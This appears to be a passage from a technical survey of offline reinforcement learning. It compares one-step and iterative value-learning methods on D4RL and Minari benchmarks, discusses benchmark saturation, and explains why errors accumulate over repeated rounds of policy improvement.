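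IQL then extracts a policy by exponentially weighted cloning, the same operator as in the one-step method. The temperature $\beta$ is set separately from $\tau$. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes it as ranging from the behaviour policy to the greedy policy. Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau=0.9$ and $\beta=10$ on AntMaze, and $\tau=0.7$ and $\beta=3$ on locomotion. On Kitchen and Adroit they kept $\tau=0.7$ but lowered $\beta$ to 0.5. At $\beta=10$, an action with an advantage of 0.46 reaches the weight cap of 100. At $\beta=0.5$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets only 1.65 times the weight of an average one, so the policy stays close to a plain clone however much value learning came before.

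## What saturation means, and the scores on D4RL

A benchmark is *saturated* when its scores no longer distinguish the methods that researchers use it to compare. If the amount of value learning matters on a task, methods that do different amounts of it should score differently.

### Three kinds of tie

A task can reach this state because every method scores near the top, near zero, or at about the same level in between. The baselines that Younis and colleagues ran for Minari in November 2026 include an example of each. The six methods they trained were behaviour cloning, BC-10%, TD3+BC, CQL, IQL and AWAC, an actor-critic method that extracts its policy by exponentially weighted cloning.

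On the expert data for Hopper, all six methods score between 106.1 and 109.1. The data are so good that copying them is enough, so a better method has almost nothing to gain. On relocate-cloned, where the simulated hand must move a ball to a target, all six fail almost completely, scoring between 0.2 and 0.7, and a better method would have plenty to gain. On the "simple" data for HalfCheetah, the scores run from 45.7 to 49.5, which leaves about half the scale for improvement.

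The tie in the middle is the easiest to misread. It may mean that no method could do better with those data, or that the methods compared share a weakness that another method would not have. D4RL's hopper-medium turned out to be the second case. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) trained ten methods on it for *CORL*, a library of single-file implementations. Seven of them, including cloning, CQL and IQL, scored between 53.5 and 67.5. ReBRAC, a later extension of TD3+BC, scored 102.3, and EDAC, which trains a large set of Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate, scored 101.7. So a task is saturated only relative to the methods compared, and adding another method can show that higher scores are possible.

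Averages can also hide whether two methods tie because both do well or because both fail. In the Minari baselines, cloning and AWAC both score about 107 on the expert relocate dataset and 1.5 or less on the other two, but their averages across the three, 36.1 and 36.2, look like a tie at a middling score.

### A measure of separation

The range of scores on a task is a poor guide to whether it separates methods by how much value learning they do. On Minari's expert data for Walker2d, five methods score between 100.3 and 102.3 and AWAC scores 29.4. The range is large, but all it records is that one method broke down. A more useful number compares the best of each camp:

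$$G=\max_{m\,\in\,\text{iterative}}\text{score}(m)\;-\;\max_{m\,\in\,\text{non-iterative}}\text{score}(m)$$

The non-iterative methods are plain and filtered cloning, return-conditioned methods and one-step methods. The iterative methods are the actor-critic methods and IQL. A positive $G$ means that repeated value learning reached a score that copying the data's behavior, or improving on it once, did not.

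Training the same method from a different random starting point, or *seed*, gives a different score, so $G$ should be compared with the spread between seeds. If a paper reports that spread for both winners, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the spread of their difference is roughly $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$. A gap smaller than this is not evidence that either method is better, while a gap several times larger is probably real, though it may still be too small to matter.

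The measure slightly favors whichever camp enters more methods or tries more settings, because the maximum of several noisy scores rises with the number of scores. It also depends on which methods were compared, as hopper-medium shows.

### One round against many

In 2021, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the one-step method on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets and the four "cloned" Adroit datasets. For each dataset and each of their three improvement operators, they tried six values of the hyperparameter that controls how far the policy may move from the clone. They trained three seeds with each value and chose the best value by running the policies in the simulator. They then trained seven more seeds with that value and reported the mean of all ten. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes.

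They compared these scores with the best that the D4RL paper had reported for any iterative method. The simplest operator, which samples actions from the clone and takes the one with the highest value, beat the published score on ten of the sixteen datasets. The KL-penalised operator did best on hopper-medium, with 83.3 against 58.8, and on halfcheetah-medium, with 55.6 against 46.3. Random data were the clear exception, and on halfcheetah-random the best one-step score was 6.9 against a published iterative score of 35.4.

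This comparison, like much of the early literature, is flawed because it mixes releases of D4RL's locomotion datasets. The one-step runs used v2, while the scores in the D4RL paper come from the original v0. Emmons and colleagues treat the two as not comparable because v2 corrects problems in v0. When Fujimoto and Gu ran TD3+BC on both with identical settings, its score on hopper-medium fell from 99.5 on v0 to 59.3 on v2, and its score on walker2d-medium-replay rose from 25.2 to 81.8.

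A fairer comparison sets the one-step scores against iterative scores on the v2 datasets. Emmons and colleagues took the TD3+BC scores from Fujimoto and Gu and ran CQL themselves. The gap in the table is the higher of the TD3+BC and CQL scores minus the best one-step score.

| Dataset | Best iterative in the D4RL paper (v0) | Best one-step (v2) | Better of TD3+BC and CQL (v2) | Gap on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
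| halfcheetah-medium | 46.3 | 55.6 | 49.1 | −6.5 |
| hopper-medium | 58.8 | 83.3 | 64.6 | −18.7 |
| walker2d-medium | 81.1 | 86.9 | 83.7 | −3.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 47.7 | 42.4 | 47.3 | 4.9 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 48.6 | 94.1 | 97.8 | 3.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 26.7 | 71.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.7 | 93.5 | 90.7 | −2.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 102.1 | 102.0 | −0.1 |
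| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.0 | 112.9 | 110.1 | −2.8 |
| halfcheetah-random | 35.4 | 6.9 | 18.6 | 11.7 |
| hopper-random | 12.2 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| walker2d-random | 7.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 | −3.6 |

When the methods are compared on the same release of the data, the one-step method no longer wins on the medium-replay datasets. On walker2d-medium-replay, it goes from leading by 45 points to trailing by 14.5. It still leads on the medium datasets, ties on medium-expert, and trails the iterative methods on halfcheetah-random. The comparison remains uneven, because the one-step scores are the best of three operators, each tuned for the dataset, while TD3+BC used one setting throughout.

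Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, which is the stronger evidence. They varied only the number of rounds, keeping the code, the data release and the KL-penalised operator fixed.

| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step (5 rounds) | Iterative (100,000 rounds) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 | −8.2 |
| hopper-medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 | −29.1 |
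| walker2d-medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 | −9.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 | −0.8 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 | −2.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| hopper-random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| walker2d-random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | −1.0 |

The gap here is the better of the two many-round scores minus the one-step score. On hopper-medium it is −29.1, so the one-step method scored higher. The standard errors are 1.4 for the one-step method and 0.6 for the iterative one, which makes the gap about nineteen times the standard error of the difference. The clone alone scored 49.8. One round of improvement raised the clone's score by 33.5 points, and 100,000 rounds raised it by 4.4 points in total.

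On halfcheetah-random the iterative method leads by 9.4, about five times the standard error. That lead is solid too, although a score of 16.3 still means very poor running.

The iterative method in this table omits refinements that other authors add, such as ensembles of Q-networks, penalties on the Q-values and early stopping. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that it performs about as well as earlier actor-critic methods with a similar penalty. The table therefore shows only that extra rounds hurt this algorithm on medium data, for reasons the next section discusses. Other iterative methods can beat the one-step method there. ReBRAC, for example, scores 102.3 on hopper-medium, compared with 83.3 for the one-step method.

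### You Only Evaluate Once

At about the same time, Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, reached a similar result with a more elaborate one-step method. It first learns the distribution of the behaviour policy's returns from each state. It then fits a Q-function to the behaviour policy's values and lowers the estimate for any untried action when that estimate exceeds roughly the best return in the distribution. The method uses five copies of the network and takes the lowest of their estimates.

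They tested it on 23 D4RL datasets with three seeds and took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. They count five datasets on which it beat the best earlier model-free method. Three of the leads are tiny (0.1 on hopper-random, 0.2 on hopper-medium-expert and 0.6 on hammer-cloned). The lead on walker2d-medium-replay is larger, 41.9 against CQL's 32.6, and the largest is on kitchen-complete, 63.2 against 43.8. But Emmons and colleagues later tuned plain behaviour cloning on kitchen-complete and got 65.0, where the D4RL paper had recorded 33.8 for cloning. The lead on kitchen-complete is therefore little evidence that learning values of any kind helps.

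The method also did much worse than CQL on some tasks, scoring 4.5 against 35.4 on halfcheetah-random and 5.9 against 51.0 on the mixed Kitchen data. A variant that could only choose actions from the log scored 40.4 on that Kitchen data.

In the comparison by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, two entries in the column of best iterative results, 111.9 on hopper-medium-expert and 56.9 on pen-cloned, are published scores for behaviour cloning. No iterative method had beaten behaviour cloning on either dataset.

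In their most informative experiment, Goo and Niekum changed only CQL's training target, taking the next action from the logged data instead of the learned policy. This turns CQL into a one-step method with the same penalty. Over six Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the original averaged 54.3 and the one-step version 58.0. Each version scored higher on some datasets (78.8 against 65.0 on walker2d-medium, 63.0 against 83.0 on walker2d-medium-expert), and with three seeds the averages are indistinguishable. This agrees with the result of Eysenbach and colleagues that a strong CQL-style penalty can pull the values back to those of the behaviour policy.

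On hopper-medium both versions scored about 32. MOReL, which learns a model of the simulator from the log and trains a policy inside it, had scored 95.4, so the methods, not the data, again limited the tied scores.

### TD3+BC and Decision Transformer

TD3+BC still learns values iteratively, and Fujimoto and Gu simplified the rest of the algorithm. Their paper is often cited alongside these results as further evidence that simple methods suffice, but it doesn't show that iterative value learning is unnecessary.

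On fifteen v0 locomotion datasets with five seeds, TD3+BC's scores added up to 979.3. Fisher-BRC, then among the best methods and much more complicated, reached 974.6, CQL 764.3 and behaviour cloning 595.3. The standard deviation of the totals was 33.4 for TD3+BC and 108.3 for Fisher-BRC, so the 4.7-point difference between them is negligible. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, compared with a little over two hours for Fisher-BRC and over four for CQL. Fujimoto and Gu tuned their one hyperparameter on two Hopper datasets with a single seed, then kept it fixed. Behaviour cloning scored 384 points less than TD3+BC in total, or about 26 points per dataset, so value learning clearly helped in this comparison.

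The same paper's second comparison, with Decision Transformer, bears more directly on value learning. Over the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets in v2, Decision Transformer's published scores total 672.6 (standard deviation 16.6), and TD3+BC's total 677.4 (standard deviation 45.6). The difference is about half a point per dataset.

The two methods' totals tie partly because their leads on individual tasks cancel out. Decision Transformer was 21.8 points ahead on hopper-medium-replay, where TD3+BC's score varied by 18.8 between seeds, and TD3+BC was 15.2 points ahead on walker2d-medium-replay. Neither dataset is saturated with respect to these two methods, despite the tied totals.

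Fujimoto and Gu also found that the final policies were erratic. With every offline method they examined, including TD3+BC, the worst of ten test episodes and the worst of the last ten evaluations in a training run could both be far below the average. Policies trained online with TD3 showed little of this variation. The scores below can therefore depend a great deal on when training stops and the policy is evaluated.

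### Cloning with a target

Emmons and colleagues put the families side by side. They trained their own return- and goal-conditioned networks with five seeds and 200 test episodes, tuned plain and filtered cloning with similar care, ran CQL and Decision Transformer where they needed scores, and took the rest from the original papers. These are the averages, with the number of datasets in brackets:

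| Group | BC | Filtered BC | Decision Transformer | Return-conditioned | Goal-conditioned | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL (own run) | CQL (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert (3) | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 100.0 | – | 102.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 | – |
| Medium (3) | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 | – | 74.8 | 63.8 | 65.5 | – |
| Medium-replay (3) | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 57.4 | – | 61.7 | 62.4 | 77.1 | – |
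| Random (3) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | – | 6.9 | 7.0 | 10.1 | – |
| Kitchen (3) | 51.5 | 36.7 | – | 1.0 | 54.0 | – | – | 18.9 | 48.2 |
| AntMaze (6) | 16.7 | 41.4 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 53.5 | 20.9 | 27.3 | 11.4 | 50.6 |

The medium-expert row is the clearest case of saturation. The six methods that use the rewards score between 99 and 105, with filtered cloning highest at 104.3. Plain cloning scores only 71.7, so selecting good trajectories over bad ones helps, but selecting them once by total return is enough.

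In the medium-replay row, CQL leads by about 15 points, 77.1 to 62.0. Emmons and colleagues identify the random data as the weakness of their approach. The return-conditioned network averages 3.8 there, barely above plain cloning. Nearly all of the iterative methods' advantage on this data comes from HalfCheetah, where CQL scores 18.6, TD3+BC 11.0 and the return-conditioned network 3.9. On the random data for Hopper and Walker2d, no method reaches 10, so all the scores are near the bottom of the scale.

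On Kitchen and AntMaze, the gap between methods can depend heavily on whose run of a method is used. The published CQL results average 50.6 on AntMaze, but Emmons and colleagues got 11.4 when they ran open-source CQL code with its authors' hyperparameters. The published average is about level with that of the goal-conditioned network (53.5), whose design uses the fact that the reward is for reaching a place, while the rerun scores below plain behavior cloning.

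### The gap against the noise

Tarasov and colleagues are the best source for a comparison that uses one codebase and gives a spread for every score. They ran each method on the original D4RL data with four seeds and reported the score of the last policy from each run. They used published hyperparameters where these worked, but CQL needed so much extra tuning that they call it "extremely sensitive" to them. Their non-iterative methods are cloning, BC-10% and Decision Transformer. Their iterative methods are four standard ones from 2020 and 2021 (TD3+BC, AWAC, CQL and IQL), plus ReBRAC and two ensemble methods, EDAC and SAC-N. The table gives $G$ twice, once with only the four standard iterative methods and once with all seven. Each score's spread is in brackets.

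| Dataset | Best non-iterative | Best of four iterative | Gap (spread) | Best of seven iterative | Gap (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.5 | 50.0 (AWAC) | 7.6 (0.8) | 68.2 (SAC-N) | 25.7 (1.5) |
| hopper-medium | 65.1 | 67.5 (IQL) | 2.4 (4.1) | 102.3 (ReBRAC) | 37.2 (1.6) |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.2 | 107.4 (IQL) | −3.7 (7.9) | 109.5 (ReBRAC) | −1.7 (2.6) |
| maze2d-large | 35.7 | 215.5 (AWAC) | 179.8 (28.4) | 215.5 (AWAC) | 179.8 (28.4) |
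| antmaze-medium-play | 2.0 | 65.8 (IQL) | 63.8 (11.7) | 89.5 (ReBRAC) | 87.5 (3.4) |
| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 | 42.0 (IQL) | 42.0 (4.5) | 52.3 (ReBRAC) | 52.3 (29.0) |
| pen-cloned | 64.4 | 85.7 (AWAC) | 21.3 (17.0) | 102.8 (ReBRAC) | 38.4 (8.0) |
| relocate-cloned | 0.2 | 0.0 (IQL) | −0.1 (0.1) | 1.7 (ReBRAC) | 1.5 (2.6) |

Hopper-medium is saturated for the four standard methods, where the gap is about half the spread, but it is among the rows in the table that best separate the newer methods. Hopper-medium-expert and relocate-cloned are saturated for both sets of methods.

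The absence of any one-step method inflates some of these gaps. If the best one-step scores of Brandfonbrener and colleagues joined the non-iterative camp, the gap with all seven methods would shrink from 37.2 to 19.0 on hopper-medium and from 25.7 to 12.6 on halfcheetah-medium. The larger list would still separate the camps, but against the four standard methods the one-step method would win both rows. (These scores come from another codebase with more tuning, so the arithmetic is rough.)

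AntMaze scores also depend on how the trajectories are filtered. Tarasov and colleagues kept the top 10% of trajectories and scored zero on the large mazes, but Emmons and colleagues kept every successful trajectory and scored 28.0 on large-play. Their goal-conditioned network scored 32.4. ReBRAC leads that network by about 20 points on large-play, but its scores there vary by 29 between seeds. On the "diverse" data for the same maze, ReBRAC scores 64.0 with a spread of 5.4 and still leads by about 27 points.

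### The regenerated data in 2026

Younis and colleagues published the newest broad set of scores with Minari in November 2026. They used Tarasov and colleagues' code with its settings unchanged. The maze and Adroit tasks come from the regenerated D4RL, and the locomotion tasks come from Minari's own MuJoCo collection. Each score is an average over the datasets in its task group.

| Group | BC | BC-10% | TD3+BC | AWAC | CQL | IQL | Gap |
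|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 82.3 | 73.2 | 62.0 | 84.6 | 67.3 | 83.4 | 2.3 |
| Hopper | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 0.3 |
| Walker2d | 85.0 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 0.8 |
| PointMaze | 58.3 | 50.4 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 44.8 | 27.6 |
| AntMaze | 47.0 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 72.8 | 31.9 | 48.6 | 25.8 |
| Pen | 78.4 | 40.6 | 50.6 | 91.3 | 22.8 | 86.9 | 12.9 |
| Door | 36.9 | 36.9 | 1.3 | 41.6 | 31.4 | 40.4 | 4.7 |
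| Hammer | 53.9 | 53.6 | 37.1 | 55.6 | 0.3 | 57.5 | 3.6 |
| Relocate | 36.1 | 32.9 | 0.6 | 36.2 | 0.3 | 36.0 | 0.1 |

On the three Hopper datasets, the six methods average between 94.5 and 96.1, and plain cloning ranks in the middle. On the nine individual locomotion datasets, the gap ranges from −1.0 to 3.5. At least for these six methods, the new locomotion collection was already saturated as a test of value learning when it was released.

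The data are part of the reason. Cloning the "medium" Hopper data scores 94.5, so the policy that produced them was already close to the expert, and even the "simple" data yield 83.4. The labels also mean something different from D4RL's. In D4RL, according to *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a HalfCheetah score of 0 corresponds to a return of −280 and a score of 100 to 12,135. Minari's stronger expert earns about 16,260. Cloning Minari's medium data scores 95.2 on the new scale, or roughly 127 on D4RL's, while cloning D4RL's halfcheetah-medium data scores about 42.

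On AntMaze, however, cloning falls well short of the best iterative method. Average scores range from 31.9 for CQL to 72.8 for AWAC, with cloning at 47.0, just behind IQL. The smallest maze has become easy, with cloning scoring 97.7 and 95.3 on its two datasets. In the medium and large mazes, AWAC beats the best cloning score by 33.3, 40.4, 64.0 and 10.7 points. Yet AWAC scored 0.0 on all four of the corresponding original datasets in Tarasov and colleagues' runs, where CQL and IQL did best among these six methods. The regenerated data come from a different maze implementation and planner, and the ranking of the iterative methods is now very different.

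Any single number here is weak evidence, because each is the mean of only three seeds and Younis and colleagues give no spread, so readers can't compare the gaps with the noise. In Tarasov and colleagues' runs, the spread on the medium and large AntMaze tasks was often between 3 and 13 points for the methods that worked at all, so the 10.7 on the large "diverse" maze could easily be due to chance.

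They also report the best checkpoint, the highest evaluation score during training. This favours lucky evaluations, especially in locomotion, where each evaluation lasts only ten episodes. It also favours unstable methods. Younis and colleagues chose it because TD3+BC, AWAC and CQL can diverge late in training on narrow data. The bias therefore mostly helps the iterative methods, which makes the ties in locomotion more convincing and the gaps in the mazes less convincing.

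Finally, nobody tuned the settings for the new data. CQL, the only one of the six that runs without normalised states in this code, collapses on hammer and relocate, and TD3+BC fails on door and relocate. Those failures are weak evidence of what the two methods could do with tuning. Younis and colleagues present the scores as sanity checks, "not a leaderboard".

### Tasks that still separate the camps

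Across the original and regenerated data, the mazes separate iterative from non-iterative methods most reliably. In the regenerated PointMaze, the successor to Maze2d, the gaps are 30.4, 27.0 and 69.5 points from the smallest maze to the largest, and the original maze2d-large has the widest gap of all. The medium and large AntMaze tasks also show a gap in both versions, but its size depends heavily on which non-iterative methods are included. A later section covers whether these tasks show a gap because they require stitching.

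Among the Adroit tasks, only pen has a consistent gap. In the Minari runs, the gap is 20.4 points on the human data and 11.6 on the cloned data. Hammer has gaps of 12.2 and 10.2, but its scores are below 28 and no spread is reported. Scores on door and relocate are at the floor on human and cloned data, apart from a lead of 7.9 on door-human, and at the ceiling on expert data.

In D4RL's locomotion suite, even the older iterative methods outscore the non-iterative ones, including one-step methods, on halfcheetah-random and walker2d-medium-replay. On the medium datasets, iterative methods lead only when the comparison includes ReBRAC or the ensemble methods. The two groups differ little on hopper-medium-expert and walker2d-medium-expert. On walker2d-medium-expert, the best of the seven iterative methods beats BC-10% by 6.2 points, which is many times the spread between seeds but small when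 both score above 108.

Researchers still rank new methods by totals over all of these rows. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (August 2026) reports the highest total among the methods it compares on both locomotion (1199.4) and AntMaze (445.8). These totals give a saturated row the same weight as one that separates methods. In Tarasov and colleagues' runs, BC-10% scores 310 points on the three medium-expert datasets alone, and ReBRAC scores 325.

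Papers still mix data releases. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (March 2026) lists behaviour cloning at 29.0 on hopper-medium, the same as its 2020 score on the v0 data, and IQL at 66.3, so learning values appears to add 37.3 points. When Tarasov and colleagues ran both methods on v2, behaviour cloning scored 53.5 and IQL 67.5, a gain of 14.0.

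## Why one round of improvement is often enough

In the controlled comparison by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, extra rounds of improvement lowered the scores on all three medium datasets. During training, the iterative method's scores often rose for a while and then collapsed. A heavy penalty for departing from the cloned policy prevented the collapse but also limited improvement. The one-step method worked with a much wider range of penalties, and its best penalty was usually lighter.

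"Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation" attributes the instability of iterative methods to distribution shift, which leaves too little data for judging a changed policy, and to *iterative error exploitation*, in which each round builds on the errors of the previous one.

### Too little data about the new policy

Suppose a log holds 1,000 runs, and the improved policy always picks an action that the behaviour policy picked 90% of the time. About 900 of the logged runs still match what the new policy would have done after one step, but only about 5 do after 50 steps. An estimate that used only matching runs would therefore rely on about 5 of them. Bootstrapping reduces this problem by combining transitions from different runs, but does not remove it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite theoretical results in which the amount of data needed to evaluate a new policy grows exponentially with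 the length of the task, even when the log covers the states and actions well.

To measure this effect alone, they had to rule out harm from repeatedly using the same data. They saved 90 policies from various points in iterative training on halfcheetah-medium, with different penalties and seeds. The clone then generated 1,000 new trajectories, and they trained a fresh Q-network on this data for each saved policy. They then ran each policy in the simulator three times from each of 1,000 logged state-action pairs and compared the returns with the network's estimates.

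The squared error was larger for policies further from the clone in KL divergence, and it generally grew during training. So a changed policy is hard to evaluate even with new data and a new network. A heavy penalty kept the error down, but the policy then barely changed, and the behaviour policy's Q-function was about as useful as a newly estimated one.

### Errors that each round exploits

A real iterative method gets no new data. Every round fits its values to the same rows and starts from the previous round's network. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write the fitted Q-function as one that satisfies the Bellman equation except for an error $\varepsilon$ at each state and action:

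$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\hat Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]+\varepsilon(s,a)$$

The error may come from too few rows or from the limits of the network. They assume for simplicity that it is the same for every policy, which is roughly right if it depends mainly on the data. Subtracting the Bellman equation of the true $Q^{\pi}$ leaves

$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\varepsilon(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\hat Q^{\pi}(s',a')-Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

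This is another Bellman equation, with $\varepsilon$ in the place of the reward. Unrolling it over time gives

$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The errors therefore act as a second reward, and repeated improvement optimises the sum of the real reward and the errors. The behaviour policy does not favour actions with positive $\varepsilon$, and the errors along its path are small because its own actions have the most data. The first improvement tilts the policy towards actions with positive errors. The next evaluation adds up the errors along the tilted policy's path, and the next improvement tilts it further. At a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step that always has the same sign adds up to 10. The errors also tend to be largest where data are scarce, and the policy is moving towards those regions.

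A one-step method is also exposed to the errors, but it uses only the sum along the behaviour policy's path, and only once.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a 15 by 15 grid. The top right corner gives a reward of 1 on every step, and cells along the left and bottom walls give a random reward with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The behaviour policy takes the best action 20% of the time and otherwise moves at random, and the dataset contains 100 runs of 100 steps. The learner knows the effect of each move and has to estimate only the rewards, so $\varepsilon$ is the same for every policy. In the run they show, the policy is best after one round, and later rounds make it worse.

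Bad cells can look attractive when the log contains few visits to them. If it contains one visit to each of ten noisy cells, the highest of the ten rewards will be about 1.04 on average, slightly more than the reward in the good corner. With 25 visits to each, the highest of the ten average rewards would be about −0.19, and the corner would be the clear choice.

The simulator's rewards in D4RL are not noisy, so the errors come from the network. Brandfonbrener and colleagues still think the grid is a useful model, because a robot can fall in many ways that don't appear in a log of decent running.

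The same bias appeared on halfcheetah-medium, where the Q-network that the policy had trained against overestimated the returns from simulator runs. A network trained separately on new data did not have this bias, although its squared error also grew as the policy moved away from the behavior policy. This contrast is the best evidence that exploitation is a separate mechanism, since distribution shift alone should affect both networks. However, it comes from one dataset and one algorithm, and that algorithm does not reduce overestimation by training two Q-networks and using the lower estimate, as TD3 and its descendants do.

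Bootstrapping also accumulates error when there is no distribution shift. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tests this on a combination-lock task with 512 states, using data that cover the states and actions uniformly. Standard Q-learning, which looks one time step ahead before using its own estimate, built up large errors. Bigger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. A method that improves the policy only once should have the same problem if it bootstraps, because its estimates also pass through a long chain of backups.

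### When more rounds win

More rounds spread errors further, but they also spread real information about rewards further. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this benefit with a small change to the grid example. The new behaviour policy still moves at random 80% of the time, but in the remaining 20% it takes the worst action, down or left, instead of the best. Many rounds do much better than one on data from this policy.

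The new policy visits the noisy walls more often, so the learner estimates their rewards more accurately and has fewer errors to exploit. The policy also reaches the good corner less often, so its values in distant cells contain little information about the corner. This hurts a method that stops after one evaluation.

The random data in D4RL resemble this case, and the iterative method did win on halfcheetah-random. To see how much competent behaviour it takes to reverse this result, Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed trajectories from halfcheetah-random and halfcheetah-medium, keeping the dataset size fixed and varying the medium share from 0 to 100% in seven steps. The one-step method overtook the iterative one at a surprisingly small medium share. The experiment covers one robot with three seeds per setting, but it suggests that the advantage of iteration on random data is fragile, and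 logs from real systems usually contain some competent behaviour.

### A strong penalty leaves little for a second round

When the new policy stays close to the behaviour policy, the two have similar values, so a second evaluation adds little. In the two-decision example from earlier, suppose we apply exponentially weighted cloning with a mild temperature of $\beta=0.5$ to the original log, in which a third of the visits to $s_1$ go up. After one round, the policy goes up 45% of the time. A second evaluation therefore raises the value of going left from 0.33 to 0.45, still below the 0.5 for going right. The policies from both rounds slightly favour going right and earn about 0.48 from $s_0$.

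With $\beta=3$, the policy after the first round goes up 91% of the time. The second evaluation then puts the value of going left at 0.91, so the policy switches to left and its return rises from 0.65 to 0.82. The second round helps only because the first changed the policy enough to change the values.

There is also a formal guarantee for small steps, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues take from earlier work on online learning. Let $g(s)$ be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$, measured by the behaviour policy's Q-function, and let $g_{\max}$ be its largest absolute value in any state. Then

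$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\mu}}\Big[g(s)-\frac{2\gamma\,g_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\mu(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $d^{\mu}$ is the distribution of states that the behaviour policy visits, and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that share no actions. The right-hand side has the same form as the one-step objective, which is the advantage under the behaviour policy's values minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. The guarantee is weak because with $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front of the distance is 198 times $g_{\max}$, so the bound can be positive only if the average distance is below about 0.005. In practice, users replace this factor with a tuned penalty. Brandfonbrener and colleagues know of no similar guarantee for iterative methods.

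A penalty on the Q-function has a similar effect. Eysenbach and colleagues, who proved that a CQL-style penalty can bring the values back to the behaviour policy's, also tested this prediction. In small grids that satisfy their assumptions, the penalised and one-step methods gave practically identical action probabilities. They then ran ordinary CQL on a grid designed to make the one-step method fail, where the one-step policy moves away from the high reward in three cells. CQL did the same with a penalty weight of 10, but behaved like plain Q-learning with a small weight.

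They repeated the comparison on 100 random variants of the grid, looking only at states where CQL departed from the best action. In most variants, CQL agreed with the one-step method in those states far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Agreement was highest at a moderate penalty. A very heavy penalty pushes CQL closer to the behaviour policy than the one-step policy is.

On four D4RL datasets, the resemblance between CQL and one-step RL was looser. The CQL policy's actions moved closer to the logged ones during training, though on medium-replay data they began to drift away again after 500,000 updates. An explicit penalty on the policy kept its actions much closer to the logged ones, with about a third of the squared error. Eysenbach and colleagues also checked whether each method underestimates returns, as CQL is known for doing. The one-step values were underestimates on all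 four datasets, as expected for values of the weaker behaviour policy, but CQL overestimated returns on two of them.

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, replaced TD3+BC's single policy network with a chain of up to four. The first network stays near the logged actions, each later one stays near its predecessor, and only the last one controls the robot. They tested this on nine D4RL locomotion datasets with many values of $\alpha$, the weight on the value term. A larger $\alpha$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the data, and the standard setting is 2.5.

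| Weight on the value term, $\alpha$ | One policy network | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| above 3, up to 20 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| above 20, up to 80 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

Splitting the improvement into smaller steps makes little difference when the policy is pulled toward the data at the usual strength, but a large difference when the pull is weaker. This doesn't quite compare one round with many, because both versions keep retraining the Q-function throughout. They differ in how the policy gets from the data to its final actions.

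Choi and colleagues also ran a control in which the later networks stay near the first one instead of near their immediate predecessors. It scored about the same on average, so staying near the predecessor cannot fully explain the gain. In a chain, the first network supplies the next actions for the training targets and has its own, smaller $\alpha$. Much of the gain may come from combining targets near the data with a final policy that moves further from it. A one-step method takes this idea to its limit, since its targets use only logged actions.

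### Environments where crude values are good enough

One round of improvement can find the best policy as long as the behaviour policy's values rank the actions correctly, even if those values are far too low. In the two-decision example, going left has a value of 0.5 under a random policy, half of what it could be worth, but left would still rank first if going right gave a reward of 0.4.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how often one round of improvement on a random policy is enough. They used 155 environments from common benchmarks (67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds), with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. Transitions are deterministic and actions are discrete, so a program could list every state and compute exact values. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking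 the highest-valued action under the random policy's Q-function is optimal.

The result also predicts which environments are easy for ordinary online learning. PPO, a popular online algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

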